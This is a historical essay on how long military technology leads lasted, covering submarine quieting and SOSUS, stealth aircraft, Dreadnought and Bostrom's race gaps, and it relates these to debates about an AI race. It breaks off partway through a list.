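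James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept this work secret and made little use of it, partly because computers at the time were too slow. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. American companies built products on the published versions. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, when web browsers were already using RSA to protect online payments.

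## How did the United States gain and lose its lead in quiet submarines?

From the early 1960s to the mid-1980s, American submarines could usually hear Soviet nuclear submarines long before the Soviets could hear them. The US Navy used this lead to follow Soviet missile submarines on patrol, ready to sink them if war began. The lead lasted about twenty years, five times as long as the monopoly on the atomic bomb. As with wartime codebreaking, it depended partly on the other side not knowing how much it was revealing.

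### How to hear a submarine

Radar is almost useless under water because seawater absorbs radio waves, so navies search with sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener's position, and it can detect a noisy target from farther away because the sound travels one way instead of two.

Submarines make noise in three main ways:

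- Machinery. Pumps, gears and generators shake the hull, which passes the vibration into the water. Each rotating machine produces steady tones at its own frequencies.
- The propeller. At speed, the blades create bubbles that collapse loudly, which engineers call cavitation. The blades also produce a very low tone that depends on how fast they turn.
- Flow. Water rushing over the hull makes a broad hiss.

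USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, looked almost unbeatable in exercises in 1955. It never had to come up for air, and it was too fast for the escorts' active sonar to follow. But it was noisy all the time, because the pumps that cooled its reactor had to keep running, while a diesel submarine was noisy when it ran its engines to recharge and very quiet on its batteries.

*The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War, describes how the navy built a new way of hunting submarines around this weakness. Low-frequency sound travels farthest, but a sonar needs a long array of underwater microphones, or hydrophones, to tell where it is coming from. The Americans developed the idea for these arrays from a German wartime device. In 1952 the submarine K-1, which had a large array on its bow, heard another submarine running its diesels 30 miles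 away. K-1's captain was used to ranges of two to five miles.

An array on the seabed could be longer still. The geophysicists Maurice Ewing and J. Lamar Worzel had found that a deep layer of the ocean traps low-frequency sound and carries it great distances. They reported in 1948 that a four-pound charge of TNT would probably be audible 10,000 miles away. Bell Laboratories began work on the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, in 1950, and Western Electric installed the first test array in the Bahamas the next year. Each early array had 40 hydrophones spread over 1,000 feet and connected by cable to a listening station on shore. By 1974 the system had 22 installations, along both American coasts and near the straits that Soviet submarines had to pass through.

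SOSUS operators looked for the steady tones of machinery. Their equipment split the incoming sound into narrow frequency bands and averaged each band over time. Averaging evens out random noise, but a pump's steady tone stays in the same band and gradually stands out. This method raised the detection range from about 100 miles to the width of an ocean in good conditions. In July 1962 an array off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine as it crossed the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

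### How the Americans made their own submarines quiet

SOSUS worked just as well against American submarines. In 1961 arrays on the east coast of the United States tracked the missile submarine *George Washington* all the way to Britain. The navy's designers therefore set out to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect, and they could use its recordings to check whether they had succeeded.

Their main solution was the raft, which they introduced on USS *Thresher* in the early 1960s. They put the turbines, gears and pumps on a platform instead of bolting them to the hull, and the platform's flexible mounts absorbed much of the vibration. The raft made the submarine larger, more expensive and a few knots slower. It also required flexible pipes that could carry seawater at high pressure.

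Most of the other improvements were small. Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, told Congress in 1965 that there were "no secrets or no real magic" in the technology, and that the navy had made its submarines quiet by examining every piece of machinery and every connection to the outside. USS *Gurnard* was surprisingly noisy, although engineers found nothing wrong with its design. The noise came from many minor faults in contractors' parts, which the shipyard had not checked well enough. The navy had to impose strict quality control on its yards and their suppliers.

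The United States gained this lead by spreading careful engineering practice through a whole industry, not by being first with a single invention. This is close to what Ding means by diffusion, although the industry had only one customer.

### What 20 decibels are worth

Engineers use the sonar equation to work out how far away a listener can detect a submarine. It is a sum in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels multiplies the power of a sound by ten:

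*Signal excess = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT*

- SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is, measured close by.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on the way.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise at the listener, including noise from the listener's own vessel.
- AG, the array gain, is how much of that noise the hydrophones shut out by listening in one direction.
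- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand above the remaining noise before an operator or a computer can recognise it.

The listener can detect the submarine if the result is zero or more. In the simplest case, sound spreads evenly over a growing sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. The transmission loss is then 20 × log₁₀(*r*), where *r* is the distance in metres.

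Take two submarines that differ by 20 decibels, so that one puts out a hundred times less sound power than the other. The numbers here are only for illustration:

| | Noisy submarine | Quiet submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | 150 dB | 130 dB |
| Background noise minus array gain (70 − 20) | 50 dB | 50 dB |
| Detection threshold | 10 dB | 10 dB |
| Loss the listener can tolerate | 90 dB | 70 dB |
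| Detection range | 32 km | 3.2 km |
| Area one listener covers | 3,100 km² | 31 km² |

The quiet submarine can be heard from only a tenth as far away, so each listener covers a hundredth of the area. A navy would need a hundred times as many listeners to watch a whole sea, but only ten times as many to form a line across a strait. This is one reason the Americans preferred to wait at straits.

Real oceans are more complicated. In the deep layer that SOSUS used, sound spreads sideways but hardly up or down, so it weakens more slowly with distance. The same 20 decibels can then cut the range by a factor of up to a hundred, so quieting shortens the range of a network like SOSUS more than the table suggests. Elsewhere, sound from a submarine near the surface bends down and comes back up in rings about 25 to 30 miles apart. A listener can sometimes hear a submarine in one of these rings but not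 when it is closer, and a little quieting may make it inaudible throughout a ring. Neither effect occurs in shallow water. Seawater also absorbs some sound, especially at high frequencies. A submarine has no single source level, since it may be quiet at most frequencies but have one loud pump.

A submarine that moves fast makes more noise and also hears less, because its own noise drowns out the target's. Quieting therefore made American submarines harder to hear and helped them hear better.

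### Following the missile submarines

The lead was most valuable against submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet Yankee-class submarines, which went on patrol from the late 1960s, had to come fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range, and they had to pass the SOSUS arrays to get there. An American attack submarine could then pick one up and follow close behind, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, patrol aircraft could often find the Yankee again with help from SOSUS and direct the American submarine back to it. USS *Batfish* followed a Yankee in the Atlantic in the spring of 1978, according to a declassified navy patrol report.

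Cote thinks both sides assumed that if a war began, the barriers would stop Soviet missile submarines still in port from getting within range of the United States, and the Americans could sink the few already on patrol. One American admiral compared a Yankee-class submarine on patrol to a "tethered goat". In 1975 the *Boston Globe* reported that the Soviets had moved some of their best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the Yankees.

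From 1973 the Soviets had a better solution, the Delta-class submarine. Its missiles could fly between 3,500 and nearly 5,000 miles, far enough to hit the United States from the seas north of Norway and Russia. The Deltas didn't have to pass any barrier, and the rest of the Soviet navy could guard them in home waters, in areas Western analysts called bastions.

In the 1970s, some analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which does research for the US Navy, worked out that the Soviets planned to fight this way. CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight* recounts that naval officers did not believe them at first, because the officers expected Soviet submarines to attack Atlantic shipping as the U-boats had. Secret intercepts later confirmed the analysts' view.

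If American pressure caused the bastions, they were a large strategic gain for the United States, because a Soviet attack submarine guarding a Delta could not attack the convoys bringing reinforcements to Western Europe. But the Soviets may have had other reasons for creating them. In CIMSEC's interview *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, one of those analysts explains that Moscow planned to use its land-based missiles to win a war and its sea-based missiles to make the victory last. The sea-based missiles had to survive to the end of the war, so a cautious planner would have guarded them well even against a weaker enemy. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that the Soviets had long preferred defence, and that longer-range missiles let them act on that preference.

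The longer range of the Deltas' missiles made the bastions possible, and doctrine gave the Soviets a reason to protect these submarines. American pressure best explains why they used so many of their best attack submarines to do so. Soviet exercises also changed. In 1975 they practised sending forces into distant oceans, but in later years they practised hunting enemy submarines and protecting their own missile submarines.

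The lead did not let the United States disarm the Soviet Union. Most Soviet warheads were on land. Brooks, an American ambassador who had commanded a submarine, argued after the Cold War that no prudent planner could count on finding even a large fraction of the missile submarines. Most outside analysts also doubted that the Americans could hunt successfully in the bastions, where much of the water was shallow and ice covered part of it. Cote replies that the Soviets behaved as if the sceptics were wrong. Their behaviour is evidence that the American threat influenced them, but not that the hunt would have succeeded in a war.

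### Should a country reveal a secret advantage?

The Soviets could fear American tracking only if they knew about it, but then they could try to stop it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets have built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks them but have not yet told anyone about it. Some weapons, such as a new tank, still work after the enemy learns about them, but others work only while they are secret, and so cannot be used to deter anyone.

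In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article, Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a secret military capability if it could replace it once the enemy found a countermeasure, and if the enemy would probably be slow to find one. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to replace their communications. But the Americans reportedly said nothing about Canopy Wing, a programme to jam Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could fairly easily have repaired the weaknesses it exploited.

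Submarine tracking in the 1960s and 1970s looked more like Canopy Wing. The Americans had nothing to replace it with, and they knew from their own experience that quieting submarines worked. They protected SOSUS much as the British had protected Ultra. Crews following up a SOSUS contact with a Soviet submarine used only passive sonar to avoid revealing that they had found it, and aircraft often practised on diesel trawlers instead.

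Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, points out that a state can show what it can do while hiding how it does it. He also warns that crews who never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly. Green and Long agree that deception can help. In the 1980s the Americans let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked, but apparently fed them false details about how they worked.

The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable reader of official American statements since 1970 would have inferred that the United States meant to attack Soviet missile submarines. But those statements did not prove that the United States was able to do so.

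In the 1980s the navy became much more open. At least three times it sent its whole attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow. In 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, described in a magazine the plan to enter the bastions. By then Soviet submarines were becoming quieter, so the navy had less to lose by being open.

### Spies, milling machines and dates

People usually blame two leaks for the end of the American lead, and both were real. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, while working at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force. The keys let the Soviets read many of the navy's secret messages. After he retired, Walker relied on a friend still in the navy, and he later recruited his brother and son. The FBI arrested him in 1985.

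The other leak was commercial. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB arranged in April 1981 to buy four Japanese milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, so it could cut large propellers with very smooth, complex curves. Toshiba Machine made them, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computer controllers. Both sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The machines arrived in 1982 and 1983.

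Dates are a good test of how much each leak mattered:

| Date | Soviet submarines | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Yankees go on patrol and are still loud | Walker begins selling keys |
| 1973 | First Deltas, also loud | |
| 1978 | Victor III, much quieter | |
| 1981 | US Navy realises how quiet the Victor III is | Soviets order the milling machines |
| Mid-1980s | Akula, close to American standards | FBI arrests Walker |

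The Victor III attack submarine entered service three years before the Soviets ordered the milling machines, so the machines cannot explain why it was quieter. Cote thinks it was probably the first Soviet submarine with rafts like *Thresher*'s. Its propeller was still noisy, and Watkins told the Senate in 1984 that towed arrays designed for low frequencies, such as those a propeller makes, had detected it every time.

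The Toshiba machines probably did help with the last step in quieting the Akula, which was its propeller. Cote believes that they let the Soviets make the swept-back blades that a quiet propeller required. The timing is possible but tight, because the first Akula was ready within about two years of the machines' arrival. The Akula's other quieting methods had already appeared on the Victor III, so the Soviets had adopted those without the machines.

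That makes the damage estimates of the time look too high. When the sales became public in 1987, members of Congress claimed that restoring the American lead would cost as much as $30 billion, and blamed the two companies for the loss. Senator Jesse Helms called the sales a betrayal of the free world. The Reagan administration opposed compulsory sanctions because it feared that allies would become less willing to cooperate on export controls, but Congress imposed them in 1988. For three years, the sanctions banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and kept their parent companies out of most federal contracts. Wrubel used the case in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* to argue that CoCom needed stronger controls.

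Walker's dates fit better because he started spying about ten years before the Victor III, which is long enough to design and build a new class of submarine. Cote writes that Walker's information showed the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were, and that American analysts finally understood after his arrest why Soviet naval exercises had changed so much. Green and Long also say that a spy ring, presumably his, revealed the tracking to Moscow, and that the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability they lost.

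But learning about the danger did not quickly make Soviet submarines quiet. In 1976 American experts, who had predicted that the new Deltas would be quiet, were embarrassed to find that they were still loud. Walker had by then been selling cipher keys for most of a decade. His information may well have changed where the Soviets sent their submarines sooner than it changed how they built them, since rebuilding loud submarines takes longer than replacing a broken cipher.

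### Why did the lead last so long?

The Americans introduced sound-isolating rafts in the early 1960s, and the Soviets probably did so in 1978. The American Sturgeon class entered service in 1967, and the Soviets matched its quietness with the Akula in the mid-1980s. By both measures, the Soviets were about seventeen years behind.

The Soviets did not need to discover a scientific secret, because Morse's explanation of the American method was in the public record of Congress in 1965. He told the committee that he expected the Soviets to follow. American planners expected this too and kept improving their submarines to stay ahead, but the Soviet effort did not come. The Soviets spent heavily on other things, including the Alfa class, which was very fast and could dive very deep.

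Soviet institutions also made quieting difficult. The shipyards belonged to powerful ministries outside the navy's control, and the navy had trouble forcing them to accept the expense. No Soviet leader seems to have pursued quieter pumps and bearings as urgently as Stalin pursued the atomic bomb. How long a lead lasts can therefore depend as much on the rival's priorities as on the difficulty of the technology.

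Once the Akula was at sea, the Americans struggled to track it. One participant said that the entire navy had to deploy to find a single submarine. The latest American boats were still quieter than the Akula, and most of the American fleet was quieter than the Soviet missile submarines, but the navy could no longer rely on hearing the best Soviet boats from far away. It experimented with closer cooperation between ships, helicopters and submarines, and with a powerful low-frequency active sonar. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone found out whether these would be enough.

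### China's submarines

China has followed a similar path but started later. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Chinese Type 094 missile submarine was noisier than the Soviet Delta III of the 1970s. In 2023 researchers writing for the US Naval War College predicted that its successor, the Type 096, would be roughly as quiet as Russia's improved Akulas, partly because China had learned from Russian designs. If they are right, American submarines will find Chinese missile submarines much harder to follow than they found the Yankees, unless better signal processing, perhaps using AI, partly compensates for the fainter sound.

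The 2023 estimate was a prediction about a submarine that had not yet gone to sea. Holmes warns that outsiders find it very hard to judge Chinese warships in peacetime, and anyone who has recorded the real noise of a Chinese submarine has good reason to keep the recording secret.

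## How long have other military technology leads lasted?

The atomic bomb, wartime radar, codebreaking and quiet submarines are famous largely because they affected a war or the Cold War. People remember less about weapons that gave one side a head start but had little effect, so the famous cases probably make leads look more useful than they usually are. The table adds six other technologies, several of which disappointed the countries that fielded them.

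| Technology | First fielding | First rival equivalent | First countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship (HMS *Dreadnought*) | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 (34 months) | Torpedoes and mines, already in use | Britain stayed ahead at sea but had to rebuild its fleet |
| Lethal poison gas | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 (5 months) | Wet cloths over the mouth, within days | A gap in the Allied line that Germany failed to exploit |
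| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 (18 months) | Armour-piercing bullets, by spring 1917 | Local gains at first, more in 1918 |
| Ballistic missile (V-2) | Germany, September 1944 | Soviet Union, 1950 (6 years) | None in flight | Thousands of deaths but no effect on who won |
| Satellite (Sputnik) | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 (4 months) | None | Prestige, and a large American response |
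| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 (34 years) | An ambush over Serbia, 1999 | Successful raids on weaker countries |

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine, and the wind carried the gas towards the Allied trenches. The French and Algerian troops there fled or died, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The German command had treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves ready to advance through the gap. Britain used chlorine five months later, at Loos on 25 September, and some of it blew back over British soldiers. In the long run Germany may have lost by starting gas warfare, since the wind on the Western Front blows more often from the west, towards the German lines.

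No other country had a missile like the V-2 before the war ended, and nobody could stop one in flight. But it carried only about a ton of explosive and often missed by several kilometres. V-2 attacks probably killed fewer people than died in the forced labour used to build the missiles. Long-range missiles became decisive only when they could carry nuclear warheads, which Germany did not have.

Sputnik frightened Americans because the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead to the United States. That rocket, the R-7, was a poor weapon because it took hours to fuel, and the Soviets deployed only a handful. Sputnik brought the Soviet Union prestige, but it also provoked a richer rival into trying harder. The United States launched its own satellite, Explorer 1, less than four months later, and in 1958 Congress created NASA and funded a large expansion of science teaching.

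### HMS *Dreadnought*

Before 1904 the Royal Navy was usually content to be second with a new design. As Ross (2010) explains in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, British shipyards could build complicated warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's. If another country developed a good design, Britain could study it and still be the first to build it in large numbers. This policy is close to what Ding would recommend, since it relied on a broad industrial base and left the inventing to others.

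Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became head of the navy in October 1904, abandoned it. A typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, but at longer ranges they could not tell the splashes of different guns apart. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and no medium-sized guns. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which let it sustain about 21 knots, compared with 15 to 18 for older ships.

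In 1903, the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for an all-big-gun battleship like Britain's later *Dreadnought*. Japan began building one five months before Britain did, but ran short of 12-inch guns and fitted only four of the planned twelve. The Americans had started design work in 1904 but moved slowly. Britain finished *Dreadnought* in fourteen months, partly by taking guns and turrets meant for other ships.

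*Dreadnought* made all older battleships obsolete. Britain had the most of these, so Germany could now start a new race almost level. 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) notes that critics have blamed Fisher ever since for throwing away Britain's advantage. Germany's first equivalent, *Nassau*, entered service on 1 October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. No war came in that time, so Britain never used its lead in battle. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with big guns but thinner armour) to Germany's 17, because it had kept building them faster.

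Britain could not have stopped the change to all-big-gun battleships by waiting, which weakens the criticism that it made its own older fleet obsolete by building HMS Dreadnought. Japan and the United States were already working on such ships, and the first American ones were complete by early 1910, so waiting would have protected the old fleet's value for three or four years at most. Britain's decision to go first also cost Germany money, because the larger ships did not fit through the Kiel Canal, which Germany finished widening only in 1914.

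Fisher may not have wanted a new race in battleships. The traditional view, from the historian Arthur Marder, is that he built *Dreadnought* to meet the German threat. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that he built it to demonstrate technology for a different kind of navy, based on submarines and battlecruisers. The spending plans for 1905–06, which included four armoured cruisers and only one battleship, support Ross's view. Fisher had also written in 1904 that submarines would soon make the English Channel and the Mediterranean too dangerous for any fleet. If Ross is right, Fisher lost control of what the ship led to, because other navies and his own copied the battleship and neglected the rest of his plan.

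### Stealth aircraft

The strength of an aircraft's radar echo depends more on its shape than on its size. A flat panel reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a tilted panel sends nearly all the energy away from the radar. A rounded surface always has some part that faces the radar and reflects energy back to it. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle are worse, because a wave that bounces off both returns directly to the radar. Ordinary aircraft have many such corners in their tailfins and engine intakes.

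Designers can therefore build an aircraft from tilted flat panels, but the panels' edges still scatter radar waves in many directions. Physicists call this bending and scattering diffraction. Older calculations treated each point on a panel as if the panel went on forever, which works in the middle but fails near the edge. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, worked out a correction for the electric currents near an edge and published it in Moscow in 1962. By most accounts, the authorities let him publish because they saw no military use for it. His correction mattered most for shapes that turned their main reflections away from the radar, because the edges then produced much of the remaining echo.

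The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971. In 1975, Denys Overholser, an engineer at the American company Lockheed, used its theory in a computer program to calculate the total radar echo from an aircraft made of flat panels. Computers of the time could not model curved surfaces in the same detail, so the first stealth aircraft had flat, angled surfaces. A test aircraft called Have Blue flew in December 1977. Both Have Blue aircraft crashed during testing, but the radar results were good enough for the Air Force to order a full-sized attack aircraft, the F-117. It became operational in October 1983, but the government did not admit it existed until 1988.

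Reducing an echo shortens a radar's range less than one might expect. The pulse spreads out on the way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. The detection range is then proportional to the fourth root of the radar cross-section, the measure of how strongly an aircraft reflects:

*R* ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

Reducing an aircraft's radar echo a hundredfold cuts the range at which radar can detect it only to about a third, whereas the same reduction in noise can cut the range of a listening sonar to a tenth. Cutting radar range to a tenth takes a 10,000-fold reduction. Suppose that radars 100 kilometres apart can each detect an ordinary fighter at 200 kilometres, so that their coverage overlaps heavily. They would detect an aircraft with one ten-thousandth of the echo at only 20 kilometres, leaving gaps 60 kilometres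 wide between them.

Rivals could read Ufimtsev's book, but it did not explain how to build a stealth aircraft. A shape chosen for its radar echo flies badly, so the F-117 needed computers to adjust its controls constantly to keep it stable. A badly fitted panel or a raised screw could make the aircraft easier to detect by radar, so factories had to build with unusual precision and ground crews had to keep repairing the radar-absorbing coating. The Americans also had test ranges for measuring very faint echoes, and they kept what they learned there secret. The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defence, and after it collapsed in 1991 Russia had little money for new aircraft. China's J-20 entered service in 2017 and Russia's Su-57 at the end of 2020. Theft may have helped China. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft,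 but the J-20 had already flown in 2011.

A partial countermeasure to stealth appeared well before any rival built an equivalent aircraft. The shaping that hides a stealth aircraft from radar works poorly against wavelengths of a metre or more, which are comparable in size to parts of the aircraft. On 27 March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 with a missile system designed around 1960. They watched for it with an old long-wave radar and switched on their targeting radar only for seconds at a time. Predictable American flight routes also helped them. But long-wave radar is usually too imprecise to guide a missile, and stealth aircraft remained hard to shoot down.

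### Bostrom's list of technology races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected lags between rivals while trying to estimate how far one AI project might get ahead of the next. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, lists six technologies and gives the approximate gap between the leader and the nearest follower:

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Launching a satellite | 4 |
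| Launching a human into space | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | 4 |
| MIRV (one missile with several separately aimed warheads) | 60 |

He concludes that the leader in a strategically significant technology project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He also thinks these leads have shrunk over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain over a thousand years after the Chinese.

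Bostrom chose these six technologies because the rival superpowers regarded them as important, for either military or symbolic reasons, so both sides were trying to develop them. The list leaves out technologies that one superpower pursued while the other was slow to start, such as quiet submarines, and these had the longest leads. The average of Bostrom's six gaps is a little over two years, but adding stealth alone would raise it to nearly seven.

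The six gaps are also not fully independent. The Soviet Union's first ICBM, first satellite and first human spaceflight all used versions of the same rocket, the R-7, so the three shortest gaps come from one contest to build large rockets, which the Soviet Union and the United States had both begun soon after the Second World War.

Bostrom acknowledges in a note that the gaps are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what counts as equivalent. The one-month gap in human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth with Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight, and the Americans did not put anyone in orbit for another nine months. For ICBMs, the choice of milestone even changes which country led. Bostrom puts the United States first based on deployment, but the Soviet R-7 made its first long test flight in August 1957, and the American Atlas did not fly its full range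 until November 1958.

### Are most technologies races at all?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the idea of a technology race is usually misleading. Being first to electricity, cars or computers made people like Edison and Ford rich, he writes, but it hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. He grants that countries have raced for particular weapons in wartime, above all the atomic bomb. But he considers the bomb unusual because it is "a binary technology", which a country either has or lacks. When the United States built stealth bombers, he writes, its enemies had slightly worse planes that were slightly less stealthy. Alexander was answering people who oppose slowing AI down in case China wins, and he expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber unless it starts to improve itself explosively.

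Ding would agree with Alexander about inventors, but not that the balance of power stayed the same. Stealth is also a poor example of a small difference, because America's rivals had nothing comparable for 34 years. A bomber's radar echo can be reduced gradually, but at some point it becomes small enough for the bomber to slip between two radars, so a gradual improvement can have an all-or-nothing effect on a particular defence. The bomb was also less all-or-nothing than Alexander suggests, because for most of its monopoly the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union with them.

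One reader objected in the Astral Codex Ten comments that these civilian technologies were races and that losing them hurt. The United States dominated car-making from about 1900 until the 1960s, and by the Second World War its army relied on trucks while Germany's still depended heavily on horses. Others replied that Germany had a smaller industrial base and was short of oil, so a better start in cars would not have saved it. They have the stronger case, since Germany did have the better start when Karl Benz built his car there in the 1880s. The American army's advantage came from how widely Americans used cars. Another reader suggested that American soldiers handled tanks well because so many had grown up driving.

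Daniel Kokotajlo makes a better objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argues that a great power thirty years further ahead of the others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. On this view, Alexander's examples changed little because no great power's overall lead was ever long enough. That also makes the argument hard to test, and the available comparisons all involve very unequal opponents.

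Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition of about the same size, with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead, beat it in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 troops. But the coalition was also much richer and better trained than Iraq, and its lead came from guided bombs, night sights and satellite navigation as well as stealth. The United States had an even larger technological lead over the Taliban, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

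Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter, discussed an older case, in which a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Their technological lead was far more than thirty years, but they also had many local allies, and the diseases they carried killed much of the population. In the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains that such gaps seldom open between modern powers because an inventor usually gains more by selling a technology widely than by hoarding it. The exception is war, when a technology may stay within one country or alliance. Britain's gift of the magnetron to the United States fits this pattern.

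### How often does a lead matter?

Of the six technologies in the first table, only stealth clearly helped its owner win campaigns while its opponents had nothing similar, and those opponents were Iraq and Serbia. One in six is not a reliable estimate of how often leads help, because memorable successes such as Enigma and memorable disappointments such as the V-2 are more likely to be listed than a dull weapon that gave one side a modest edge for a year. Some leads may also have prevented wars or remained secret, so they can't be counted.

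A fair estimate would need a list of projects written before their results were known, such as every weapon that one government gave top priority in a given year. Researchers could then record whether each project worked, when rivals caught up and what it had achieved by then. Neither Bostrom nor Alexander attempts this.

Stealth and quiet submarines show that leads over a great power can last for decades, even when the basic science is public. But a longer lead is not always worth more. Germany's six-year lead in ballistic missiles gave it no decisive advantage, while the American codebreakers who identified Midway as Japan's target needed their lead for only a few weeks.

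## What distinguishes these technologies from electricity and computing?

Being first gives a strategic advantage when a technology's lead time is longer than its conversion time, the period needed to get a strategic result from it. The table compares the two periods for seven technologies, counting both from first fielding. The figures are rough, and those for submarines and computing depend heavily on which events one picks.

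| Technology | Lead time | Conversion time | Did the lead pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, against Japan | 4 years | Days | Probably, by shortening the war |
| Atomic bomb, against the Soviet Union | 4 years | More than 4 years | Mostly not, though it reassured allies |
| Magnetron radar, against U-boats | About 6 months | 2 or 3 months | Yes, along with other improvements |
| Codebreaking (U-boat Enigma from December 1942) | About 2½ years, until the war ended | Weeks | Yes, in ships saved |
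| Quiet submarines | About 17 years | 5 to 10 years | Yes, though no war tested it |
| Stealth aircraft | 16 years to the first loss, 34 to a rival equivalent | 8 years, to the Gulf War | Yes, against weaker countries |
| Electricity | 3 years at most | 40 to 50 years | No |
| Computing | About 2 years | Almost 50 years | No |

In the table, computing starts with the stored-program computer that ran in Manchester in 1948. American engineers had similar machines by 1950, but computers took far longer to change the economy. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

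The table lists the atomic bomb twice because conversion time depends on the opponent. Japan was already losing, while a war against the Soviet Union would have taken hundreds of bombs.

The comparison fails for the V-2. Germany had a long lead in ballistic missiles and used them as soon as they were ready, but they were too weak and inaccurate to change the war. Calling the V-2's conversion time infinite would make the comparison true by definition, because any lead that achieved nothing would count as too short. The comparison is useful only if people can estimate conversion time in advance, as General Kenney did in 1948 when he judged that a successful attack on the Soviet Union would take far more bombs than the United States had.

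The comparison also says nothing about gains that don't come from a lead, such as Britain's gain from radar in 1940.

Germany built power stations at about the same time as the United States, so the American lead in having electricity was too short to matter. But Germany adopted electricity less widely, and the United States kept a profitable lead in using it for decades. Whether Germany had an equivalent therefore depends on whether that means having the technology or using it as widely.

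### Why some technologies pay quickly

New technologies gave an advantage soonest where few people had to change how they worked. Adapting American bombers to carry the atomic bomb was a small part of the project, and a convoy could benefit from a decrypted message just by changing course. Patrol aircraft crews had already been hunting U-boats with older radar for two years when they received ten-centimetre sets. Britain's first radar stations, by contrast, were of little use until the air force had spent about five years reorganising around them.

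Making submarines quiet took longer because shipyards and suppliers throughout the industry had to work more carefully, but they all answered to one customer. Electrification required thousands of factory owners to decide separately to rebuild their plants.

Narrow technologies bring benefits sooner than general ones, mainly because a device with one purpose usually requires only a few organisations to adapt. Those organisations also know from the start what they want it to do.

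Whether a technology arrives in a sudden jump matters less to strategic advantage than one might expect. The V-2 was an enormous jump, as the atomic bomb was, but it gave Germany little strategic advantage. American submarines became quiet through many small improvements, and that lead lasted far longer than the American nuclear monopoly.

### Electricity and submarines in Britain and Russia

The most direct comparison of a general technology with a narrow one is by Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance at DeepMind. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, examine how electricity and submarines changed armed forces up to the First World War. They call the effect of a general-purpose technology on an armed force a "general-purpose military transformation", and expect it to have three features:

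- It comes from many different uses, not from one weapon.
- It takes decades.
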